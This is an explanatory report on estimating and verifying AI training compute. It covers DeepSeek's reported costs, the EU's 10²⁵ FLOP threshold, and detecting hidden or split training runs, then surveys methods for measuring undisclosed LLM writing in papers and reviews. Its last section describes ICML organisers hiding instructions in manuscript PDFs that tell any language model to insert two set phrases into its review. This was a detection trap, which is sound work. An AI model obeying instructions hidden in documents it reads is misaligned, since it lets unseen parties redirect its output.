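The reported 2.664 million chip-hours are about 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by that gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. An H800 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so DeepSeek's chips would have run at about 35% of that peak.

The software developer Simon Willison compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens using 30.84 million chip-hours. All of Llama's 405 billion parameters are active, so the same calculation gives about 330 trillion operations per second per chip. DeepSeek's chips were therefore hardly faster than Meta's. V3 took about an eleventh of the chip-hours because it has about an eleventh as many active parameters.

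The comparison is slightly generous to DeepSeek, which did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers. The 8-bit peak is about twice as high, so V3 reached only 17% of it. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gets 23% because it assumes a slower version of the H800. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pre-training on H800s usually achieves 15% to 35% of peak.

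Epoch AI even suggests that the run was surprisingly expensive. V3's experts sit on different chips, so the chips must constantly send each other data. Epoch AI calculates that delivering tokens to the experts, only one of several such transfers, could have taken 11 days if all the data had crossed the slower network between servers. DeepSeek avoided much of the delay by keeping traffic on faster links and calculating while data was in transit.

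Other claims about the same model would have failed the test:

| Claimed chip-hours | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 231% | 115% | Impossible |
| 900,000 | 103% | 51% | Impossible in 16-bit, hard to believe in 8-bit |
| 1,500,000 | 62% | 31% | Possible, but unusually efficient |
| 2,664,000 | 35% | 17% | Ordinary |
| 10,000,000 | 9% | 5% | Wasteful, or the hours include other work |

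DeepSeek's claim passes this test, but its numbers all come from one document. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, while nobody outside the company can count the training tokens or chip-hours. If DeepSeek had used 29.6 trillion tokens and 5.3 million chip-hours and reported half of each, the implied speed would be the same. The test can therefore expose a developer who understates only the hours, but not one who understates tokens and hours by the same proportion.

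Critics suspected such a lie mainly because V3 seemed too good for its computing power. Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model, took about twice as much and performs clearly worse. Epoch AI attributes the difference to better model design, perhaps along with better data, and finds no evidence that DeepSeek underreported. Later models support this explanation, and a good model trained with so little computing power no longer looks suspicious. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP according to Epoch AI, and it scores higher on Epoch AI's capability index than OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released only four months earlier.

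### What $5.6 million does not buy

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that its figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and that the final run never had to restart from an earlier point. The company could still have abandoned other runs before that one.

These omissions can be large. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with the total that three companies spent on computing power for research and development. The final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. If V3's final training was a similar share of what DeepSeek spent to develop it, the full amount would be between $25 million and $58 million. This estimate is rough, because each company's share covers all the models it released in about a year, and the share for a single model may be quite different.

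Some of the training data also took computing power to produce. In the last training stage, DeepSeek trained V3 on answers from an early R1-series model. DeepSeek lists only 5,000 chip-hours for that stage, which can hardly include training the R1-series model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the question of whether a model's training compute should include the compute of a larger model that generated its data. There is no agreed answer, so two honest developers could report different totals for the same work.

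The $5.6 million does not cover the training that later turned V3 into R1 either. DeepSeek published no cost for that training, but Epoch AI estimated one from details in the R1 paper. The model trained for about 8,000 steps, and its answers averaged about 4,000 tokens. If each step used 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, as in DeepSeek's earlier work, the main phase took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, worth about $1 million. Half as many questions per step would have required half the computing power.

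### DeepSeek's 50,000 chips

The best-known challenge to the $6 million figure came from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H800. It also estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate.

Their estimate and DeepSeek's figure can both be true because they measure different things. The 2,048 chips used to train V3 are about 4% of 50,000, and the training would have used less than 1% of the chip-hours that 50,000 chips can provide in a year. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek shares the 50,000 chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two use them for trading, research and serving customers as well as for training. Patel and colleagues call the $6 million headline wrong because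 it leaves out most of the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek's report had also pointed out this omission.

The estimate of 50,000 chips is much harder to check than the training figure. Patel and colleagues introduce it with "we believe" and name no source. They are "confident" only that the company's hardware spending exceeded $500 million, which is less than a third of their estimate for the servers. The count also mixes very different chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, some of which smugglers may have supplied. If the other 30,000 are H20s, which are about 15% as fast as an H100, the total is roughly 24,500 H100-equivalents.

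V3 doesn't support the larger figure of 50,000 chips either. At $2 per chip-hour, even $58 million of research would keep that many chips busy for only about 24 days. DeepSeek may have had plenty of other uses for them, or it may have had far fewer chips.

### Estimating a model from 2026

In April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of V4-Pro. This model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that its training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 6-FLOP rule reproduces this number from the 49 billion active parameters and the 33 trillion tokens that Trilogy AI reports:

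6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴

An estimate of this kind does not need chip-hours, but they help in judging whether DeepSeek could have done the work. At V3's speed, the work would have taken 7.9 million H800-hours, or about 33 days on the 10,000 H800s in SemiAnalysis's count. DeepSeek may have used other chips, but it could easily have supplied that much computing power.

Epoch AI labels the estimate "Likely", a grade it defines by the width of a 90% interval. The inputs suggest that the estimate could be too low by much more than it could be too high. DeepSeek describes the data only as "more than 32T" tokens, but using exactly 32 trillion would lower the estimate by just 3%. The calculation covers only pre-training, after which DeepSeek trained separate versions of the model for different subjects and combined what they had learned into one model. If this added about 19%, the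 proportion Epoch AI estimates for R1's main phase, the total would be 1.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Hardware, model size and test scores

Many developers publish neither the size of a model nor the amount of training data. Epoch AI's table of models up to June 2026 has no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5, for example. Analysts can then try to estimate the computing power from the developer's chips or the model's test scores.

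A discussion of Anthropic's Claude Mythos under *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the hardware method. It assumes a run on 200,000 H100s, or a similar amount of Amazon's chips, for three months at 40% of their 8-bit peak:

200,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Every factor in the estimate is a guess. If Anthropic used half as many chips for half as long, the total would be a quarter as large. Analysts often have a fair idea of how many chips a company has, but they are much less certain what share it devotes to one run. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that the long-term trend would also predict roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, which makes the estimate reasonable, though it is still not based on a measurement of Mythos.

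The third method uses the fact that models trained with more computing power tend to score higher on tests. Epoch AI fitted curves to the scores of models whose computing power was known, then used the curves to estimate computing power for the rest. To test this, it left out the known models one at a time and estimated each one's computing power from the others. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

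One of the method's worst errors was for DeepSeek-V2, V3's predecessor, whose scores implied 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. The method counts efficient design as extra computing power, and V3's critics appear to have made the same mistake. A similar error for V3 would have given an estimate of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The method is even less reliable for reasoning models such as o1, which do better partly because they compute for longer when answering, and Epoch AI did not use it for them.

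Two methods give estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute that differ by a factor of about three. Its test scores imply 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than Epoch AI's speculative 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. Yet Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more than GPT-5. GPT-4.5's cost also suggests a higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training GPT-4.5 cost around $200 million, and that training xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million and took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the same price per operation, GPT-4.5 would have taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

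When the methods disagree, an estimate from model size and data is usually best if the developer has published both. A hardware estimate is more useful as an upper limit, since no run can use more chips than its developer can get. Estimates from test scores are a last resort, especially for a developer known for efficiency.

### The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP

These differences can have legal consequences under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that develops such a model and offers it in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. This duty has applied since August 2025, and it covers foreign companies and open-weight models. A company must notify the Commission even if it argues that its model does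 not pose a systemic risk.

The threshold applies to cumulative training compute. Under the Act's preamble, this includes pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). The total is therefore larger than the 6-FLOP rule's estimate for pre-training alone. It is probably much smaller than the compute a company uses for all its research, since the preamble does not mention experiments or abandoned runs.

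DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is well below the threshold. V4-Pro's pre-training is only 3% below it, so even modest later training would put the model above it. V4-Pro is more likely than not above the threshold, but only DeepSeek has the records needed to check.

Outsiders can rarely decide such close cases. In 2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models it believed had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that probably had not but that it could not rule out. If a benchmark estimate can be five times too high, it is good evidence of a breach only above 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Among the models Epoch AI estimated from benchmarks, only GPT-4.5 exceeds that. Outside estimates help even less when a company divides a run to stay under the threshold.

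## Training runs hidden or split inside known data centres

The cloud company that owns a data centre, or inspectors with access to it, can check far more than an outsider who has only a developer's published figures. A developer could still try to mislead them by training a secret model alongside declared work, or by splitting one large run into jobs that each stay below a reporting limit.

### Compute accounting

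Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose checking whether the work an owner declares adds up to everything the chips did. They call this compute accounting. It can be written as a balance, much like the one for plutonium:

chips × speed × time = declared work + idle capacity + residual

If the other terms are right, no secret run can be larger than the residual.

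Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s, each able to sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or about 40% of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers. In 90 days (7.8 million seconds) they can perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If inspectors cannot account for 5% of that, the gap could hold a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. To exclude a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, they must get the residual below:

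10²⁵ ÷ (3.1 × 10²⁶) ≈ 3.2%

If a secret run could be spread over a longer period, the accounts must leave a smaller share of computing unexplained. Over a year, 10²⁵ FLOP is only 0.8% of what the same chips can do. Using 8-bit numbers could also make the run about twice as fast, which would halve the acceptable unexplained share.

One way to do the accounts is to compare the hours the chips were active with the calculated hours the declared work needed. The hours needed depend on the chips' utilisation, the share of their peak speed that they achieve, which Baker and colleagues put anywhere from below 1% to around 90%. If inspectors think a job could have run at 40% of peak and it ran at 35%, an eighth of the hours will look unexplained even though the owner is honest. The opposite mistake is worse, because if inspectors assume 35% and the owner achieves 40%, an eighth of the hours are free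 for secret work, enough for 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An error of little more than one percentage point would use up the whole 3.2%.

Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best utilisation that owners can achieve in practice and helping them reach it, perhaps with compensation. They accept that large errors would remain, and think accounting with external sensors is suitable mainly where a small amount of undeclared work is tolerable.

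An owner could also shrink the residual by declaring work that the chips never did. To check, inspectors would re-run random parts of the declared work and compare the results. Small numerical differences between runs can make honest results look false, but *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports reproducing language models' answers bit for bit on four types of Nvidia chip, though training is harder to reproduce exactly. To match the answers, inspectors would need to know the owner's hardware, software and model, and how many requests the chips processed together.

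### What a power meter can rule out

Another way to estimate the total number of operations is to measure electricity, since every operation uses some. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls. If the declared work used less energy than inspectors have to allow for, the owner could use the difference for undeclared work.

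Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. Using measurements on Nvidia A100s, they got an upper bound of 116% of the machine's peak capacity. The bound can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. It assumes that every uncertain quantity takes the value most favourable to a cheat, which may be impossible in a real schedule. But they also found a schedule that could hide work equal to at least 41% of peak capacity.

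Inspectors can lower the bound on hidden computation by learning more than the total energy, for example by re-running the declared work at the clock speed and voltage they observed. With all such restrictions, the bound falls to 5.9% of peak capacity. The 100,000 H100s have a peak capacity of 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days, so if the same figure held for them, their operator could still hide 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is more than four times the EU threshold, so energy totals alone cannot rule out a hidden training run above it.

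### Recognising training from outside the chip

Power readings may be more useful for showing what kind of work the chips are doing. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Chips answering users' requests don't work in a shared rhythm like this.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. On simulated power data, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false positive rate of 1%. A day contains 288 such periods, so a data centre that was not training AI would set off about three false alarms a day. Combining a day's readings reduced the false positive rate to 0.1% per run, and the detector still caught at least 87%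 of runs that used the most effective disguise the researchers found.

In small experiments, that disguise also increased the computing power a model needed to learn equally well by 93% to 267%. If large models needed the same increase, a developer who wanted the benefit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to hide between 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The acceptable residual in the example would then rise from 3.2% to between 6% and 12%. A detector that developers can evade may therefore still make compute accounting easier. However, the detector also responds to non-training loads with a similar rhythm.

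Sensors closer to the chip give clearer signals. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a detector built only from recordings of a chip's electric current during permitted work, which raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of periods of forbidden training, including training under five disguises. However, if the owner secretly trains a model while the recordings are made, the detector may treat training as normal and never flag it.

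Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a classifier that uses nine readings Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, memory use and power. It had a sensitivity of 98.9% and a false positive rate of 3.1%. At those rates, a large cloud company would have many false alarms to check. If 100 of its 100,000 jobs were secretly training models, the classifier would flag 99 of them, along with about 3,100 other jobs.

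Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari also invented disguises and retrained the classifier to recognise them. In the last round, the evader could study the previous version of the classifier. The retrained classifier caught only 43% to 87% of training that used a disguise of this kind that it had not been trained on. The method also needs chips whose owners cannot falsify the readings, and inspectors do not yet have protection against this that they could rely on.

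### Random checks of chip records

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of measuring everything. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the part of a model held in their memory. An inspector would later pick chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask the owner which training run produced each fingerprint. The owner would have to supply matching training records.

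The arithmetic is the same as for the random inspections that Fist and Grunewald proposed against chip smuggling. If a fraction f of the chip records belongs to a hidden run, the chance that n random picks include at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1% and n = 300, this gives 95%. In the example above, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take up 3.2% of the chips' time over 90 days, so 92 random records would be enough for the same confidence. Because the chips save fingerprints at random moments, it makes no difference whether the run occupies a few chips constantly or all of them occasionally.

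Shavit uses a fuller formula. If a chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 5% of the chips in a month-long run will save none. Fingerprints from early in a run are also not incriminating, since the developer could have stopped before reaching the limit. He therefore promises detection only of runs at least twice the limit. He also allows for a run spread thinly over a year. These are some of his results for a 90% chance of detection:

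| Size of limit (FLOP) | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

A lower limit requires more inspections, because a smaller run leaves traces on fewer chips. Several owners could also each contribute a few chips to a joint run, so inspectors would have to treat all the world's chips as one stock. For a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP and a stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. That stock equals about 30 million H100s, somewhat more than the 20.2 million Epoch AI counted, so the estimate is still about the right size.

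The formula works only if the inspectors choose the records at random and the owner cannot predict the choice or alter or delete records. Shavit assumes that a government with unlimited access to a chip could defeat its security features but would usually leave physical damage, so he wants inspectors to examine the chips themselves. Some chips would have to be exempt, such as those used for climate models, and the guarantee does not cover them.

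Finally, the inspectors must recognise a violation when they find one. Suppose a check has a 50% chance of exposing a record from the hidden run. If the checks succeed or fail independently, 300 of them still have a 78% chance of finding the run. But if the 50% reflects doubt about whether the owner's forged training records can fool the test at all, the checks will all succeed or fail together. The chance is then only 48%, and more inspections could not raise it above 50%. Shavit describes finding a reliable test for forged training records as an open research problem.

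### Compute structuring

All these checks depend on inspectors knowing which jobs belong to the same training run. A developer who rents chips could divide a run among several accounts or cloud companies so that no single job reaches the reporting limit. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) compares this to structuring, in which money launderers split up their transactions.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) considers developers who split a training run into parts, and run them one after another or at the same time, or who disguise training as other work. Its method relies on what cloud companies can measure without reading a customer's code or data. The companies know which chips a customer has rented and for how long. They also monitor energy use, traffic between servers, and data entering and leaving the data centre, and some record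 how busy each chip is.

The method has two steps:

1. The cloud company compares each job with limits on total operations, operations per second and traffic between servers. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds one or two counts as possible training.
2. For each customer, it adds up the flagged jobs that ran in sequence, and those that ran in parallel and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined total or speed is above the legal limit, an inspector investigates.

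The limit on total operations in the first step has to be far below the legal limit, or the parts of a divided run would go undetected. Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴ operations for the American reporting limit of 10²⁶, which applied from 2023 until January 2025.

They call detection likely feasible, partly because a disguise can add activity to a job but cannot remove the calculations that training needs. Slowing the run down could also help hide it, but they assume that anyone building a leading model wants to finish within about 18 months. They would set the speed limit so that a run below it takes at least three years, by which time other developers should have moved ahead. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, the limit is about 2,600 H100s at the speed used above. For the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, it is only 260, an ordinary number for a cloud customer to rent.

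The method would therefore flag a lot of ordinary work. It would even add together the computing power used for several small, unrelated models that one customer trained in succession. Seferis and Fist accept this because they consider an unnecessary inspection much less harmful than a missed training run. They also expect that few customers can afford such large jobs, which is more convincing at 10²⁶ than at 10²⁵.

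### Several providers and little traffic

A cloud company can fairly easily link jobs in its own data centres that belong to the same training run, but it cannot see jobs in a competitor's. Seferis and Fist reply that fewer than ten companies can host the largest training runs, and that these could report big jobs to one another or to a regulator. They think the main obstacle is political, since the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate.

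The companies would also need to know who their customers really are. The method adds up jobs by customer, so a developer who hid behind front companies, as chip smugglers do, would appear as several small customers. Seferis and Fist assume that identity checks can prevent this, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) finds that work on such checks is progressing too slowly.

Distributed training may also reduce the communication that links jobs running in parallel. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates after almost every step. Researchers have trained small models, with up to a billion parameters, across several locations with about 500 times less communication.

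Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold reduction in communication would leave a large and regular flow of data. A rough calculation supports them only partly. A model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 1 terabyte. If a run used 200 exchanges instead of the usual 100,000, each site would send about 200 terabytes, or 2 terabytes a day over 100 days. A cloud company could measure that, but many innocent customers send as much, so the traffic would be suspicious only if the company already thought the job was training. Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if the separate parts needed almost no communication.

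### Privacy

Cloud customers and governments may refuse any check that exposes their models or data. Seferis and Fist propose replacing customers' names with identifiers in reports, and they point out that cloud companies already collect most of the measurements. Rahman and Tajdari say their nine readings contain no code, training data or model weights.

Physical measurements can also reveal sensitive information, however. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier research in which observers worked out a model's design from the magnetic field around a chip. Baker and colleagues therefore propose analysing sensitive records on computers that both sides have secured, and releasing little more than a verdict on whether the owner complied.

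*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to network traffic. Devices on a data centre's cables would record fingerprints of all data entering or leaving. An inspector could later demand the data behind a fingerprint, and a secure facility would check it without revealing it.

### Tests on real hardware

By late 2026 researchers had tested several of the components, but the published tests were small and none covered a complete system in a large data centre:

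| Method | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Built-in chip readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | Servers with up to 8 chips, about 117 chip-hours |
| Electric current of a chip | 23.4 hours of recordings |
| Bound on hidden work from energy use | Measurements on A100s |
| Exact reproduction of models' answers | Four types of Nvidia chip |
| Training rhythm in a building's power use | Simulated data |
| Fingerprints of network traffic (Cankaya and colleagues) | Design, with a demonstration device still to be built |
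| Random checks of saved model fingerprints (Shavit) | Design |
| Adding up divided jobs (Seferis and Fist) | Argument on paper |

Rahman and Tajdari's experiments used 117 chip-hours, which a data centre with 100,000 chips uses in about four seconds. Larger runs may be easier to recognise, since the researchers' classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips, but nobody has shown that this holds for thousands of chips.

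Baker and colleagues expect that owners will be able to get around the technical checks until researchers have made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could start sooner. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and a secret run of similar size might need many people to keep quiet. These methods will become less effective if AI takes over more of the work.

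## Undisclosed AI writing in research papers and peer reviews

Unlike the records of a secret training run, research papers are public, and some conferences also publish their peer reviews, so anyone can search these texts for signs that a language model wrote or edited them. Authors rarely disclose this use. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) examined 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or 0.1%, disclosed in their methods or acknowledgements that AI had helped with the writing. Researchers have estimated the real extent in several unrelated ways, and their results range from about 1% of reviews to 89% of papers, largely because the methods count different things.

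### Words that became too common

Language models overuse certain words. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues measured this effect in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 (*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, 2025). They borrowed the approach from studies that estimated Covid deaths by comparing all deaths with the number expected in normal years.

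Suppose a word appears in 3% of this year's abstracts and would have appeared in 0.5% if language models did not exist. Models must then have written or edited at least the difference, 2.5% of abstracts. The true share is probably higher, since a model can edit an abstract without adding that word, and some of the abstracts it edited would have contained the word anyway.

The expected rate is the weak point, because nobody can observe a 2024 without language models. Kobak and colleagues extended the trend between 2021 and 2022, the last two years before ChatGPT could have had much effect:

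expected 2024 rate = 2022 rate + 2 × (2022 rate − 2021 rate)

A word that rose from 0.3% to 0.4% would therefore have an expected rate of 0.6% in 2024. A word that had become rarer was expected to stay at its 2022 rate and not fall further, which makes the excess smaller.

In 2024 "delves" was 28 times as common as expected, but it is still so rare that it gives only a small lower bound on AI use. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, which implies that models were used to write or edit at least 5.2% of abstracts. To raise the bound, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 points, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. They averaged the two and concluded that models were used on at least 13.5% of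 abstracts, or about 200,000 papers a year.

The close match between the two sets offers limited reassurance, since both come from the same abstracts and the same two-year trend. Kobak and colleagues also chose the sets to make the excess large, which could have brought in some words that rose for other reasons. Earlier years provide better evidence. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected rate by more than one percentage point. Some did during the pandemic, but nearly all of those named a subject, such as "coronavirus", whereas the excess words of 2024 were almost all style words. It is hard to think of anything except language models that would make so many biologists change their style at once.

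The bound was about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and 20% for papers from China, South Korea and Taiwan. It was 7% for the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and 41% for Chinese papers on computation. These gaps may partly reflect how well authors hide their use of models. Native English speakers might use models just as often but delete the words that sound odd. For this reason, Kobak and colleagues suspect that the true share everywhere is closer to the highest bounds.

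### From a lower bound to an estimate

In August 2026 a team including Kobak published a tighter version of the bound. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, start from the fact that the observed rate of a word is an average over papers that a model touched and papers that it did not. If *s* is the share it touched, then:

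observed rate = (1 − s) × human rate + s × model rate

Solving for *s* gives:

s = (observed rate − human rate) ÷ (model rate − human rate)

The human rate is the expected rate from before. Nobody knows the model rate, the share of model-edited papers that contain the word, but it cannot exceed 100%. Setting it to 100% gives the smallest possible value of *s*:

s ≥ (observed rate − human rate) ÷ (1 − human rate)

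In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. The older method would put the bound at 17%, and the new one puts it at 17 ÷ 67, or 25%. If the set of words is large enough, almost every model-edited paper will contain at least one of them, so the model rate will be close to 100% and the bound will be close to the true share.

Holzwarth and colleagues applied this method to 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. They estimate that 31% of abstracts in 2024 were written with some help from a model, more than double the earlier bound, and that this rose to 68% in December 2025. For full papers, the December figure is 89%. It counts any paper in which a model helped with any part, so it doesn't show how much of the text models wrote. In random 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

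In a test on simulated papers, the method recovered the true share to within two percentage points. But the simulation supplied the correct human rate, so it tested the formula and not the forecast of how people would have written in 2025. With a large set of words, a small error in that forecast can change the estimate a lot. Words from one set of 251 appeared in 95% of full papers in 2025. From this, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated a share of 68%, which implies a human rate of about 84%. If the human rate had been 90%, the estimate would be (95 − 90) ÷ (100 − 90), or 50%.

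### Mixture estimation

Another method uses samples of human and model writing instead of a forecast. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 21% of model sentences and 3% of sentences in a new collection. The simplest explanation is that models wrote (3 − 1) ÷ (21 − 1), or 10%, of the collection's sentences.

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, do this with many words at once. They treat the collection as a mixture in which a fraction α of sentences come from a model, and choose the α that makes the observed sentences most probable. That is the value that maximises:

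L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)]

The sum runs over every sentence x. P(x) is the probability of its combination of words in human writing, and Q(x) is the probability in model writing. P(x) is the product of the human frequency of each word the sentence contains and one minus the frequency of each word it lacks. This simplifies the calculation by treating words as independent, which they are not. The method does not classify individual sentences as human-written or model-written.

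The researchers took their examples of human writing from reviews submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, before ChatGPT existed. For examples of model writing, they had a language model review the same kind of papers. When they tested the method on mixtures with a known share of model text, the error was below 2.4 percentage points. In real ICLR reviews, the estimated share of model-written sentences rose from 1.6% before ChatGPT to 10.6% a year later. At EMNLP, a conference on language processing, it was 16.9%. Reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant change.

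The estimate hardly rose when a model corrected typos and grammar in a human review, but it did rise when the model expanded a reviewer's bullet points into a full review. α therefore includes text whose ideas came from a person.

In a later study, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, applied the method to papers. These are their estimates of the share of sentences in abstracts that a model had substantially modified:

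| Field | November 2022 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 2.4% | 22.5% |
| Electrical engineering | 2.9% | 18.0% |
| *Nature* family of journals | 3.4% | 8.9% |
| Mathematics | 2.5% | 7.7% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so the first column shows roughly what the method estimates when the true share is zero. In tests on known mixtures, the error stayed below 3.5 percentage points, but the method tended to overestimate low shares and underestimate high ones.

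These tests are less demanding than real use because the researchers produced the model text in the mixtures themselves, while real authors use other models and prompts. The 2024 study found that the method stayed accurate when the test text came from a different prompt. But Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two teams using mixture methods got estimates of 18% and 35% for computer science abstracts in early 2024. Choosing the wrong sample of model text can therefore cause far larger errors than those found in the tests.

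### Classifiers that judge single texts

One way to estimate AI use is to run a classifier on each text and count the texts it labels as AI-generated. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports the best-known count of this kind. Pangram, which sells such a classifier, ran it on the reviews for ICLR 2026. The classifier labelled 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in over half. It labelled no human-written reviews from 2022 as fully AI-generated.

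Pangram has a commercial interest in these numbers, but independent tests support its accuracy on the clear cases. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, found that it caught 98.3% of fully generated reviews and flagged none of those written by people. (The human reviews date from 2017 or earlier and may have been in its training data.)

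The classifier is less reliable on reviews that a person wrote and a model polished, labelling 3.1% of them as AI-generated. Saha and colleagues warn that the 21% may be too high for this reason. Their error rate suggests the effect is modest, since the corrected figure would be about 19% even if all the other ICLR reviewers had used a model for polishing. The overcount could be larger if reviewers didn't tell the model to preserve their content. Without that instruction, the model sometimes added new points, and classifiers labelled the result as AI-generated significantly more often.

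How the software divides a text can affect the results more than its error rate does. NeurIPS (2026), another large AI conference, used Pangram to check 969 submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. Pangram splits a paper into passages and classifies each one. With its usual passages of 250 to 350 words, it flagged every passage in 28.2% of the papers. With passages of about 100 words, the share fell to 2.2%.

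Neither number is the share of papers that a model wrote, because the classifier can flag a long passage when only part of it came from a model, and short passages give it less text to analyse. When the organisers tested ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, none had every short passage flagged. The organisers eventually rejected 178 submissions based on a combination of scores, authors' declarations and submission patterns. For another 123, they asked authors for evidence of how they had worked.

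Tests also give conflicting results on light editing. The NeurIPS organisers had a model make permitted edits to ten human passages, and Pangram flagged none of them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged between 64% and 80% of human abstracts after a model refined them. The two tests used different prompts and cut-off scores, so a count of "AI-written" texts is hard to interpret unless the reader knows both.

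### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes a trap that the organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set for reviewers. The conference had two policies on language models. Policy A banned their use in reviewing altogether, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish the review. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A.

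For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000. They then added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, for any language model to include both phrases in its review. The chance of picking a given pair is less than one in ten billion, so a reviewer would almost never write both by accident. The organisers estimated the probability of any false accusation among all the Policy A reviews at 0.0001, and a person also checked every flagged review.

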